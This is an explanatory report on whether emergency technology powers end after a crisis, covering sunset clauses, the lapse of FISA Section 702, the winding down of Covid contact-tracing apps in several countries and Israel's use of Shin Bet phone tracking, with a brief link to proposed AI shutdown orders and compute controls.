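# Emergency technology powers, whether they end after a crisis, and what this means for AI emergency measures

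## What is an emergency technology power, and what counts as ending one?

An emergency technology power is a legal power, justified by a crisis, to collect data, monitor people or systems, or restrict or switch off a technology. Governments took such powers after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when they widened surveillance of phones and the internet, and again during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, when many countries launched apps that recorded who had been near whom. American export controls on computer chips have rested in part on declared national emergencies. Proposals from 2026 would let governments shut down AI systems, pause AI development or limit the computing power available for it.

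Governments usually promise that emergency technology powers will be temporary. Whether they keep that promise depends a good deal on what "ending" means. A law can expire on schedule while the database officials built under it and the equipment remain in place, and another agency keeps using both. Officials can also stop using a power while the statute behind it stays in force.

### Dates, conditions and reviews

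Ordinary legislation lasts until a later law repeals it. A law or power with a *sunset clause* ends on a set date unless the legislature acts to keep it. The USA Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of October 2001, contained a typical sunset clause, under which a list of its surveillance provisions "shall cease to have effect on December 31, 2005". Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, adopt the legal scholar Ranchordás's view that such a clause conveys both that the law will expire at a set time and that the expiry depends on a decision of parliament.

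Two laws with the same expiry date can differ in what happens if Parliament does nothing. A British minister who wants to extend an expiring law typically lays an order before Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, the power ends unless both Houses approve the order. Under the negative procedure, the order takes effect and the power continues unless either House objects.

A *review clause* requires a power to be examined at set times but does not itself end the power. Canadian federal and provincial statutes fairly often require such a review after some years. In practice, the distinction between a review clause and a sunset clause can be unclear. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year sunset clause and also required a vote every six months, which Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) describes as a review. But if Parliament had rejected the motion, the minister would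 have had to end the temporary provisions within 21 days, so the vote could act as an early sunset. The Act also let ministers make a provision expire earlier or later by regulation.

Some measures have no end date and stop when a stated fact, an *end condition*, becomes true. The European Commission's *Guidance on Apps supporting the fight against COVID 19 pandemic* (2020) said that governments should deactivate contact-tracing apps, at the latest, when the pandemic "is declared to be under control". Days later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, offered two more conditions for these apps in its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020): a decision by the authorities that life had returned to normal, and the point at which human contact tracers could manage new infections on their own. These three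 conditions could easily be met on different dates, and two of them require an authority to be willing to make an announcement. The Board recommended that the law behind an app include the criteria for dismantling it and name the body responsible for deciding when they had been met.

### What can happen on the expiry date

A power *lapses* when it ends because nobody renewed it in time. Sometimes this happens because legislators refuse to renew it. In Canada, the opposition parties defeated a government motion on 27 February 2007 to extend certain investigative powers against terrorism, and the powers expired two days later. A power can also lapse when most legislators want it but cannot agree on its terms or find the time to renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies,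 expired in June 2026. Attempts to renew it had failed before the House of Representatives left for a recess, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). By November, members of both parties wanted to restore it.

*Renewal* is a decision to continue a power past its expiry date. For example, Congress moved the expiry date of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

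Sometimes a legislature passes a *replacement law* instead of renewing the old one. This new and often permanent law carries the expiring power forward. The British Parliament renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 every year until 2011, when it repealed the Act and replaced it with the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act. Anyone who tracked only the 2005 Act would count the power as ended.

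The last is the *savings clause*, sometimes called a grandfather clause, which lets an expired power continue for matters that began before it expired. Three American surveillance provisions expired on 15 March 2020, but the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* explains that they remain effective for investigations that began, or possible offences that took place, before that date. A Department of Justice letter to two senators quotes the exception, which covers "any particular foreign intelligence investigation that began before" the provisions ceased. An exception tied to a case has no end date of its own, so if an investigation stays open for a decade, the power remains available for that investigation throughout.

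### Statute, declaration and order

An expiry date can apply to a statute, a declaration of emergency, or an individual order, and each can expire at a different time. The statute is the act of the legislature that grants the power. Some statutes grant powers that can be used only after the government declares an emergency. Officials then issue individual orders under the statute, such as a demand that one phone company hand over records or an instruction to one data centre to shut down.

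Section 702 shows how long a surveillance power can outlast its statute. The statute ended on 12 June 2026, but in March a special court had reportedly approved a year of collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a savings clause that keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires. Companies remain bound by the directives they have received, so the surveillance went on as before on the day after the statute lapsed. The court's approval lasts at most a year. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress brings the law back.

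The statute that authorises an emergency declaration remains in force after the declaration ends, so a later government can use the power again by making a new declaration, without asking the legislature for a new law. Not every country uses declarations. Molloy and colleagues note that Madagascar and Colombia declared constitutional states of emergency over Covid-19, while Britain, Ireland and Singapore relied on new or existing ordinary legislation. If there is no declaration to withdraw, the end of the powers depends entirely on the dates in the statute and the orders. Sri Lanka and Somalia took some emergency measures without a clear basis in legislation, and a measure based on executive discretion may contain no provision that could expire.

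### Winding down, in five respects

*Winding down* a measure means ending it in five respects: legal authority, operation, stored data, infrastructure and other uses.

The fifth respect involves *function creep*, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. An example would be police using a contact-tracing app to check whether people are obeying quarantine, which the European Data Protection Board ruled out. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, proposes a narrower definition, "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". This covers only changes that nobody notices until they have happened. The wider definition works better for deciding whether a measure has ended, because a second use that parliament has openly approved can also outlast the emergency.

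A power can end in some of the five respects and continue in others, as an invented case shows. A country passes an epidemic act with a two-year sunset clause, and the health ministry launches an app called Nearby. Phones that run Nearby exchange random codes over Bluetooth when they come close to each other. A user who tests positive uploads the phone's list of codes to a ministry server, which matches the codes to phone numbers and sends warnings. After two years parliament lets the act lapse, and the minister announces that Nearby has ended.

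| Respect | What ending requires | Nearby, a month after the act lapsed | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No statute, declaration, order or savings clause still supports the measure | The act has lapsed and had no savings clause | Yes |
| Operation | Collection, monitoring or restriction has stopped in practice | The ministry sends no more warnings, but phones go on exchanging codes until their owners delete the app | In part |
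| Stored data | Every holder has deleted the data or made it anonymous | Phones erase their codes after three weeks; the ministry keeps two years of uploaded lists for research | No |
| Infrastructure | The operator has dismantled the servers, contracts and teams | The server contract has three years to run | No |
| Other uses | Nobody uses the system or its data for another purpose | Detectives who obtained some lists to trace witnesses still use them in open cases | No |

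The minister's announcement is correct about the law, and a critic who objects that the state still holds a record of who met whom is also right. Everyone may have followed the rules, because the ministry may hold its lists under ordinary research law and the police theirs under ordinary criminal procedure, neither of which lapsed with the epidemic act.

European regulators recognised early on that switching off an app and deleting its data are separate tasks. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board called for a procedure to stop collecting identifiers, for instance by deactivating the app everywhere or uninstalling it automatically, and for collected data to be deleted from both phones and servers. The Board allowed anonymisation as an alternative to deletion, but warned that supposedly anonymous location data has often turned out not to be, and that nobody can fully anonymise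 a single person's movements over a long period. A claim to have anonymised such records therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim to have deleted them, though outsiders can verify neither as easily as they can see that an app has gone from the app stores.

The five respects also do not matter equally. The lists in the police files can affect someone's life now. Idle servers harm nobody directly, and keeping them may be sensible preparation for the next epidemic, but they also make the measure quick and cheap to restart.

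The same test applies, with some adaptation, to powers that restrict a technology. A shutdown order is a government order to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or data centre. Its operation ends when the system may run again. The stored data are the technical records that the company had to hand over, and the infrastructure includes any remote switch that engineers installed to carry out the order. For compute controls, which are legal or technical limits on the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, the stored data might be a register of who owns which chips. Such a register would still interest tax inspectors and trade negotiators long after the danger had passed.

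### Two opposite errors

A government can keep an emergency power too long, or lose it while the danger lasts. Most writers on emergency powers worry about the first error. The European Data Protection Board warned in April 2020 of a "ratchet effect", an idea related to the theory that crises permanently enlarge the state.

Scholars discuss the second error less than the first, but officials raise it often. According to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the heads of American intelligence and the Attorney General urged Congress in November 2026 to restore Section 702, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and among troops abroad. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and collection was still running under the court's approval when they wrote. The 2015 law on cyberattack information is a clearer example, because its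 main effect is to protect companies from liability when they share such data with federal agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, counts 35 industry groups that pressed Congress to extend it. The law can expire even if everyone in that dispute agrees that cyberattacks continue. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), a long-term renewal stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted on adding a provision about speech.

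A short sunset clause makes it harder for a power to outlive its purpose, but it also creates more dates on which an unrelated dispute can end a power that people still need. Molloy and colleagues cite McGarrity and her co-authors, who studied Australia's anti-terror laws and thought it unrealistic to expect every sunset clause to end in expiry, since renewal is sometimes the right decision. A renewal should therefore be judged by whether the legislature looked properly at the evidence first.

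### Why the record is hard to read

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The March 2026 court order that keeps Section 702 collection going was still unpublished in early December. The public knows of it from lawmakers and their aides, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculated the expiry date usually given for it, 17 March 2027.

The cases are also few and similar. Sunset clauses in emergency laws are concentrated in Covid-19 laws and the counter-terrorism laws passed after 2001, and the best-known counter-terrorism examples come from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. The political scientist John Finn concluded in 2010, before the pandemic and the American lapses of 2020 and 2026, that it is extremely rare for anti-terrorism legislation to expire. Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, writes in his foreword to Molloy and colleagues that sunset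 clauses "have rarely been the subject of serious study".

Nobody seems to have counted the measures that ended quietly. A tracking system that closes on time, with its data deleted and its servers reassigned, leads to no lawsuit and very little news coverage, so the published cases probably make emergency powers look more durable than they are. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides uses that continue after a measure officially ends. How far these two biases offset each other is unknown.

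## Were Covid contact-tracing apps switched off and their data deleted?

Contact-tracing apps partly fill that gap. Dozens of governments launched similar apps within months of one another, and many later announced a closing date, so the record includes uneventful endings as well as scandals. By the middle of 2023, nearly all the best-documented voluntary apps had stopped issuing warnings. Australia, Norway and India had collected app data on central servers, and all three reported deleting it. But few of these apps closed because of a legal deadline, and servers, code and plans for a restart often remained after the apps had closed.

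How much data a government had to delete depended on the app's design. In a centralised design, phones send their records to a government server, which works out who met whom. In a decentralised design, each phone keeps its own list of codes from nearby phones and checks it against the codes of people who report an infection. Most European apps relied on Google and Apple's decentralised software (Cronin, Izdebski and colleagues, 2021, *Do EU Governments Continue To Operate Contact Tracing Apps Illegitimately?*), so most European health ministries never held a central list of contacts.

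The main cases score as follows on the five aspects of winding down. "On phones" means the government kept no central list.

| Measure | Legal authority | Operation | Stored data | Infrastructure | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: COVIDSafe | Ended November 2022 | Ended August 2022 | National store deleted September 2022; regulator checked | Ended | A crime while the Act lasted |
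| Norway: first Smittestopp | Regulator banned processing, summer 2020 | Ended June 2020 | Deleted, by the operator's account | Replaced by a new app | Ended with collection |
| Norway: second Smittestopp | Unclear | Ended August 2022 | On phones | Unclear | None reported |
| Switzerland: SwissCovid | Still in the statute in January 2023 | Ended April 2022 | On phones | Dismantled from September 2023 | Barred by statute |
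| Netherlands: CoronaMelder | Temporary act | Ended spring 2022 | On phones | Unclear | None reported |
| England and Wales: NHS COVID-19 | No act of its own | Ended April 2023 | On phones | Unclear | None reported |
| Germany: Corona-Warn-App | No act of its own | Suspended June 2023 | On phones | Restart possible | None reported |
| India: Aarogya Setu | Data protocol with an expiry date | Tracing ended; app continues | Deleted, by the government's account | Continues | Continues as a health-records app |
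| EU Digital Covid Certificate | Ended June 2023, after one extension | Ended June 2023 | No central store of certificates | WHO took over the technology | Continues under the WHO |

### Australia's shutdown law

COVIDSafe came closest to ending completely, largely because within three weeks of its launch in April 2020, Parliament had passed a law providing for its end. Phones running the app exchanged short Bluetooth signals and kept records of them. Users who tested positive could agree to upload these records to a central database, the National COVIDSafe Data Store, where state contact tracers could look for people to warn.

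Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* set a maximum of five years in prison for collecting, using or disclosing app data for any purpose outside a short list, essentially contact tracing and maintaining the system. The same maximum applied to forcing someone to use the app. It was also an offence for an employer to punish a worker, or a shop to turn away a customer, for not installing it. The Act overrode any existing Australian law that would have allowed a forbidden use. A later Act could allow one only by saying so expressly, so a government that wanted to use the data for something else would have had to ask publicly.

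The Act set no calendar date for shutting down the app. The health minister had to name a final day once satisfied that the app was no longer needed to control the virus, or no longer likely to be effective. After that day, the health department could not collect data or offer the app for download, and it had to delete the national data store as soon as reasonably practicable. The provisions would be repealed automatically 90 days after the final day.

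The minister, Mark Butler, relied on the first ground, according to the determination that the Australian Government (2022) registered on 9 August 2022. The determination took effect on 16 August. That day the department cut the link between phones and the data store and removed the app from Apple's and Google's app stores. It deleted the data store and all its backups 45 days later, on 30 September. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), then reviewed the department's evidence and interviewed its staff. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe assessment 5* (2022) confirmed the deletion and faulted the department only because most of its messages had not told users that the app could no longer collect data.

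The assessment also shows that switching off an app on millions of private phones is awkward. The department released a final "dead" version that only asked users to uninstall it, but a phone that had missed the update would still display an app that seemed to be running. Officials had to message users before deleting the data, because it included their contact details. Archives law required officials to keep the aggregate statistics.

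The duty to delete had one gap, because it covered only the national store and not the data that state tracers had legitimately received from it. While the Act lasted, its criminal penalties protected that data too, and its privacy rules and federal oversight applied to the state authorities, according to the OAIC's *COVIDSafe report May–November 2022*. These protections ended when the law repealed itself in November 2022 (on the 14th according to the official register, or the 16th according to the department). After that, only ordinary privacy law protected any copy still in a state file.

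By then hardly anyone needed the data. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) says that more than 7.9 million people had registered, but only 792 users with positive tests uploaded their handshakes, 661 of them in the state of Victoria. In 1.65 million handshakes, officials found 37,677 encounters of at least 15 minutes within 1.5 metres, and 2,829 potential close contacts. Human tracers had usually identified these contacts already. The department's *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* says that the app cost more than A$21 million and found two infected people and 17 contacts whom manual tracing had missed.

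That press release came from a new minister who was keen to blame his predecessors. But Karanasios and Molla (2022) also give the figure of two cases in *The COVIDSafe app is dead. What can we learn from this 'failure'?* They quote an independent evaluation that found the app had added to tracers' workload without adding value, but point out that Australia had few infections in 2020, so the app never had a proper trial. A federal inquiry in October 2024 still judged it ultimately unsuccessful and criticised the handling of privacy concerns (RNZ, 2024).

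The timing makes it hard to credit the Act with the closure. The last upload came in May 2021, and state authorities stopped consulting the data store after January 2022. The Act required the minister to end the scheme once "satisfied" that the app was unlikely to be effective. That was the case by late 2021 at the latest, but the government that had launched the app never said it was satisfied. A Senate committee led by the opposition Labor party called for an end to spending on the app, according to iTnews' *Senate inquiry calls for gov to wind up COVIDSafe app*. Labor won the election of May 2022 and closed the app within three months.

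The Act's review clause did not speed up the app's closure either. It required the health minister to have a report on the app's effectiveness prepared every six months. According to iTnews' *Govt forced to release overdue COVIDSafe report*, the first was long overdue when a newspaper used freedom of information law to obtain the consultants' evaluation, almost 18 months after the launch and with most of the useful parts blacked out. The Act had its main effect after the decision to close the app, when it required the department to delete the data and gave the regulator a specific list of duties to check.

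### Norway's regulator steps in

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, lasted two months. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched it on 16 April 2020 under a government regulation that ran for seven months and could be extended. The app recorded each user's location by GPS and contacts by Bluetooth, and uploaded both to a central database every 20 minutes. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, lists ways the institute collected or kept too much data. It kept location data for 30 days, although only the last 14 mattered for tracing. It also collected data from users in 353 other municipalities while testing the warnings in only three.

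In mid-June 2020 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice that it intended to ban the app's processing of personal data. According to the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), the authority argued that the app's benefit did not justify its intrusion on privacy. About 14 percent of people aged 16 and over were using it, and there were so few infections that the public health institute could not check whether warnings reached the right people. The authority also objected that users could not agree to contact tracing without agreeing to research on their movements.

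The institute stopped collecting data on 16 June and promised to delete all the data it held, although it disagreed with the authority. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, argued that there was still no vaccine or effective treatment, and that Norway was losing time it needed to test the app before the next wave. She asked users to keep Smittestopp on their phones so that the app could be restarted quickly, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020). The authority confirmed its ban later that summer, and the health authorities dropped the app for good in September.

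Her objection has some force. An epidemic system is easiest to build and debug when infections are low, but its benefits are then hardest to prove, so a proportionality test will tend to shut it down between waves. In this case, though, the design was the larger problem. Other countries were already running apps without GPS, and the Norwegian parliament had demanded that the institute separate tracing from research. The regulation's expiry date did not affect the outcome, because a permanent regulator enforcing general data protection law acted months before it. The evidence for deletion is weaker than in Australia because it comes mainly from the institute's own statements.

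In December 2020 Norway launched a second app, also called Smittestopp, built on the Google and Apple software and on code from Denmark's app. The *Oslo Law Review* article calls it harmless but probably useless. In March 2022, after Norway had stopped recommending that people test themselves and notify close contacts, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health told users to switch the app off but keep it on their phones. The health directorate had favoured keeping the app as one of the country's tools for handling epidemics, according to its *Svar til HOD på oppdrag 62*, but the institute withdrew it that August. The institute's *NIPH discontinues Smittestopp app* says this was partly to save money and partly because other European countries had closed their apps, so Smittestopp no longer worked abroad and was less useful to travellers.

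### Temporary laws in Switzerland and the Netherlands

Switzerland gave its app a legal basis by adding a provisional article, 60a, to its Epidemics Act in June 2020. The article, as it appears in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on Controlling Communicable Human Diseases* (2012), restricted the system and its data to notifying people who might have been exposed. SwissCovid stopped on 1 April 2022 under an ordinance, the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die Einstellung des Proximity-Tracing-Systems für das Coronavirus Sars-CoV-2* (2022), but Article 60a was still in the Act nine months later, on 1 January 2023.

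The Swiss government chose to keep its contact-tracing app ready for reuse. A spokesperson for the Federal Office of Public Health told The Local that the app was no longer useful because people who tested positive would not have to isolate, but that it could resume quickly if the following winter went badly. The government defended keeping its Covid certificate system on similar grounds, arguing that rebuilding such tools is slow and complicated. Switzerland dismantled the app's infrastructure from 1 September 2023. The Swiss Times' *System for Covid Certificates Will Definitely Be Shut Down* reports that officials cited a legal duty to shut the system down once it was no longer needed to manage the pandemic.

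In this case the law did eventually force the servers to shut down, 17 months after the app had stopped. The delay let officials keep the option of restarting the app through one more winter, and it did little harm to privacy because the contact records had never left people's phones. If the system had held a central register of contacts, keeping it in reserve for 17 months would have been much harder to justify.

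The Netherlands also passed a law specifically for its app, CoronaMelder. The law had "temporary" in its title and banned anyone from compelling others to use the app. The Dutch government switched CoronaMelder off in spring 2022, at about the same time as the Swiss switched off theirs.

### Britain, Germany, France and Italy

Britain and Germany ran their apps without a dedicated law. A British parliamentary committee had called for one in 2020, but ministers replied that existing data protection law was enough. The apps therefore had no statutory expiry date, and the one for England and Wales closed by administrative decision in April 2023. Germany put its Corona-Warn-App into what officials called sleep mode in June 2023. The app can stay on a phone without exchanging codes, and an update could reactivate it. It is therefore suspended rather than closed, although the difference for users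 is slight.

Both apps ran for about a year longer than the Swiss and Dutch ones. The lack of a statute may have contributed, but there was also more evidence that these apps were useful. Cronin and colleagues single out Germany for measuring whether its app worked, using surveys and data that users volunteered, and count 27 million downloads in its first ten months. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023) lists the app for England and Wales among those that show signs of effectiveness.

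France chose a centralised app, StopCovid, later renamed TousAntiCovid, partly because its government did not want Google and Apple to set the terms of a public health measure. The decree behind the app allowed data to be kept for no more than six months after the emergency period ended. The government influenced when that period ended, so each time France prolonged the emergency, it also postponed the deadline for deleting the data.

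Italy's decree of April 2020 required its contact-tracing system to shut down by the end of that year. The deadline forced the government to reconsider the system, but it chose to extend the deadline, and the app, Immuni, was still running in October 2021.

### India's app and Europe's certificate

India ended contact tracing on its Aarogya Setu app but kept the app. The government launched it in April 2020 to trace contacts by Bluetooth and location, and well over 100 million people downloaded it. No statute governed the app. In May 2020 officials issued a data protocol that would lapse after six months unless they extended it because of the pandemic. In early 2023 the government told parliament that it had discontinued the contact-tracing feature and deleted the contact data. By then the app provided access to India's digital health records, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites it as an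 example of a country turning a Covid technology into a new health data and identity system.

The government did this openly, so it counts as function creep under Koops's wider definition but not the narrow one. The protocol's expiry clause applied to the sharing of one class of data, not to the installed app. The app was the most valuable thing the emergency had produced, because no ordinary health service could have reached so many phones so fast.

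The EU Digital Covid Certificate, a signed code that proved vaccination, recovery or a negative test, had a better expiry clause than most. The regulation behind it took effect on 1 July 2021 and was due to expire after a year. The EU extended it once, to 30 June 2023, and then let it end. A second extension would have required a new regulation, proposed by the Commission and agreed by both the European Parliament and the member governments, at a time when people could travel without certificates anyway. Because the pressure to renew had gone, the certificate's expiry is weak evidence of how well such a clause would work against a government determined to extend its powers.

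The technology remained in use. In June 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that it would adopt the EU certificate system as the start of a global network for verifying health documents. The handover involved little personal data because people kept their own certificates. According to the Federal Office of Public Health, the Swiss version stored no certificates on federal servers and ran checks on the verifier's own phone. The remaining system for proving that a health document is genuine could be used for future travel restrictions as easily as for ordinary vaccination records.

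### Law, disuse or the end of testing?

The European Commission ran a gateway through which national apps exchanged warnings across borders. Nineteen countries used it at its peak in autumn 2021. They began to disconnect at the end of that year, either because they had stopped running their apps or because the special legislation had ended, according to the Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. The last had disconnected by February 2023.

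Low use explains less about the shutdowns than it seems to, because governments were willing to run apps that few people used. *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, by Massé, Reich and Simon, reports that download rates in early 2021 reached 49 percent in Ireland and 45 percent in Finland but stayed below 20 percent in most EU countries. In October 2021, Cronin and colleagues, who worked with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared ten EU countries by asking the authorities what they knew about their apps' effects. Most had made no assessment after more than a year of operation and planned to continue until the "end of the pandemic" without making one. Officials typically replied that the privacy-protecting design made evaluation difficult. The researchers accepted that it made evaluation inconvenient but pointed out that Germany had evaluated its app.

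The Civil Liberties Union campaigns on these issues, and its charge that the apps were operating illegitimately goes further than the evidence, because a missing evaluation does not prove that an app is useless. But Australia's record closely matches the finding that governments kept apps running without knowing whether they worked. An idle app causes a minister little trouble, while closing it invites questions about what it achieved. Hungary avoided those questions by quietly abandoning its app, which fewer than 1 percent of the population had downloaded.

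The closing dates suggest that countries stopped their apps because they were dismantling mass testing and compulsory isolation after the Omicron wave. Switzerland and the Netherlands stopped theirs in April 2022, followed by Estonia on 2 May, Finland on 1 June, Canada on 17 June, and Norway and Australia in August. The apps differed in other ways. Some had a dedicated statute and others, such as Canada's, did not. Finland's had one of Europe's highest download rates, while Australia's had sat idle for over a year. But a contact-tracing app can only warn contacts if users get an official positive test and report it.

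Officials often gave this reason themselves. The Swiss spokesperson cited the end of isolation, and the Norwegian institute cited the end of testing and tracing. Estonia restricted free laboratory tests to elderly and at-risk people in the same month it closed its app, HOIA, according to The Baltic Times' *HOIA mobile app to close from May* (2022). Finland's Koronavilkku was widely used until the end of 2021 and then gradually lost users, Euro Weekly News (2022) reported. Canada said the pandemic was not over when it shut down COVID Alert, according to Bayshore Broadcasting (2022).

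The apps mostly ended because the policies around them had ended. A legal deadline or a lack of users was usually not enough. The law had more effect on how thoroughly the apps were shut down. Australia's statute required deletion of the data and an independent check, and Swiss law eventually required the state to dismantle the servers. Where the law required nothing like this, outsiders have mostly had to rely on the app's design or the government's word.

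The largest comparison, an Ada Lovelace Institute review of evidence from 34 countries, supports a limited version of this. It drew on academic studies, policy papers, media reports and expert workshops, and found that most of the countries governed contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports under existing laws, while only a few wrote robust rules for the purpose. The institute attributes misuse of app data to this lack of rules, including police use in Singapore and Germany and sale to companies in the United States. Because the review relies on published evidence, it shares its bias towards cases that made the news. It also did not test whether countries with special laws deleted more data.

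The institute also warned that infrastructure such as login services and external data stores remained in place in many countries in mid-2023, which made the technologies easy to reinstate or repurpose. Some of this was deliberate, as when the Commission and the EU's disease control agency kept a procedure for reactivating the European gateway after it was retired. A published plan to restart a decentralised system is far easier to supervise than a store of old contact data that an agency keeps in case it proves useful.

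## Was compulsory tracking wound down, and who else used the data?

People could decline or delete a contact-tracing app, but compulsory tracking reached even those who had installed nothing, because governments took the data from phone companies, payment firms and street cameras. Most of these programmes had stopped tracing infections by early 2023. But several relied on databases or cameras that predated the pandemic, and security services and police kept using those.

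Check-in systems, which recorded who had entered a shop or restaurant, mostly closed in 2022 or 2023. But while they were running, police in several places obtained data that the public had provided for contact tracing.

### Israel turns to its security service

In March 2020 Israel gave part of its contact tracing to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, which usually works on counter-terrorism. The Shin Bet used a database called "the Tool", which holds metadata from every licensed phone and internet company in the country. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) explains that the health ministry sent the agency each patient's details, and the agency returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the names of people who had been close by. The tracking worked on even the simplest mobile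 phone and didn't require anyone's consent.

The Shin Bet had been filling the database for nearly two decades, but the public learned of it only when a newspaper investigated the Covid tracking. Israel's state comptroller later found that the first searches for patients' contacts, around 8 March, had no legal basis.

A week later the government asked the parliamentary subcommittee that oversees the secret services to approve the new task. Its members refused to approve it without a proper discussion, but there was no time for one because a newly elected parliament, the Knesset, was about to be sworn in and the old committees would dissolve. The government therefore issued emergency regulations overnight, according to *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (Cahane, 2020). On 19 March the High Court of Justice limited the tracking to confirmed patients. It also ordered the tracking to stop unless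 the Knesset set up the relevant oversight committees within five days, which it did. The new subcommittee then approved a narrower authorisation that ran until the end of April.

The High Court decided the main challenge on 26 April in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), which the translation library Versa published in English. The judges accepted that the government had acted lawfully in the early days of the emergency. But they held that urgency counts for less as time passes, so a temporary measure needs fresh examination before each extension. The tracking could continue only if the full Knesset passed a temporary statute. Deputy President Hanan Melcer wanted any future arrangement to keep the tracking data out of criminal investigations and trials.

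The subcommittee granted several short extensions while officials drafted a bill. In late May it confined the tracking to cases that human tracers could not solve, a limit the Shin Bet reportedly suggested. The power lapsed around 10 June after the government chose not to seek another extension, reportedly at the request of the agency's director. Infections then rose again, and on 1 July the Knesset restored the power for three weeks. On 20 July it passed a fuller law, due to expire the following January.

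The July law contained most of the safeguards a critic could ask for. The government had to declare every three weeks that the tracking was necessary and that no suitable alternative existed, and a Knesset committee had to approve each declaration. The health ministry could ask for help only when new cases exceeded 200 a day. Ministers had to get an opinion from the privacy regulator, and the subcommittee received weekly reports.

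These safeguards did little to restrain the government. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) describes the three-weekly renewals as effectively automatic, and argues that the Shin Bet's availability weakened the incentive to develop alternatives. The privacy regulator had submitted three opinions by early September 2020, calling for more human tracers and better promotion of Hamagen, the government's voluntary app, but it had no power to block a declaration.

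An unrelated constitutional rule then extended the tracking law past its expiry date. The Knesset dissolved in December 2020 because it had failed to pass a budget. Under Israel's Basic Law on the Knesset, a law due to expire around an election stays in force until three months into the new Knesset's term. The rule sensibly stops laws from lapsing when no legislature can consider them, but it also kept the controversial tracking law in force for six more months, until July 2021, without a debate or a vote to renew it.

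### The March 2021 ruling and the return for Omicron

On 1 March 2021 the High Court ruled that the government could no longer use the Shin Bet without clear limits. The vote was six to one, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a paper by Israel's mission in Geneva. The judges left the law standing but found the government's use of it unreasonable and disproportionate. They noted that Israel now had more human tracers and a vaccination campaign. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that they also feared a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent.

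About 40 percent of the messages ordering people into isolation turned out to be unjustified when examined. For example, the system could not reliably distinguish people on different floors of a building, so it flagged neighbours who had never met. Someone flagged by mistake could have to spend two weeks at home, and anyone who appealed had to stay there until officials decided.

Under the High Court's ruling, from 14 March the government could track only patients who would not cooperate with human tracers or who said they had met nobody (Ravia and Hammer, 2021, *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking*). Later that month a Knesset committee voted against even this use, but the law stayed on the books until July.

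The tracking came back for five days. In late November 2021, within days of the first reports of the Omicron variant, a new government issued emergency regulations covering only confirmed or suspected carriers of that variant. The Shin Bet could supply seven days of data instead of 14. The regulations also dropped the old threshold of 200 cases, because officials now wanted to catch a new variant before it spread. They had practised using the Tool a few weeks earlier. The High Court upheld the regulations, partly because they were brief and narrow, and the government let them lapse the same day. It cited professional considerations, but Cahane thinks opposition from both sides of the Knesset had made the planned statute impossible to pass.

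The Omicron ruling supports Cahane's (2026) argument in *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel* that an expiry date can protect a law, because judges and legislators are less willing to intervene when it will soon end. The March 2021 ruling shows the limits of this protection. By then the judges had seen a year of extensions, and the law's temporary status counted against the government.

### The texts near Al-Aqsa

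In May 2021, during clashes between Palestinian protesters and Israeli police at Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, the Shin Bet sent hundreds of Palestinians text messages in Arabic. It accused them of taking part in violence at the mosque and warned that they would answer for it. Some recipients had been in the clashes, but others only lived, worked or prayed nearby, according to *Israeli security agency defends use of threatening messages* (Federman, 2023).

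The recipients' complaints made the practice public. Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, argued that the messages breached the High Court's ruling on Covid tracking. That argument has a weakness, because the ruling concerned a civilian task outside the Shin Bet's normal remit, whereas the agency could describe unrest at Al-Aqsa as ordinary security work. Israel's attorney general upheld the use of the tracking technology. *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), describes the rest of the dispute. The agency admitted mistakes in the wording and scope of the messages but maintained that sending them was legitimate. ACRI and Adalah petitioned the High Court in 2022. The judges suggested that they withdraw the petition because the state had promised that it had learned its lessons. The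 court dismissed the case in April 2024, and no court has forbidden the practice.

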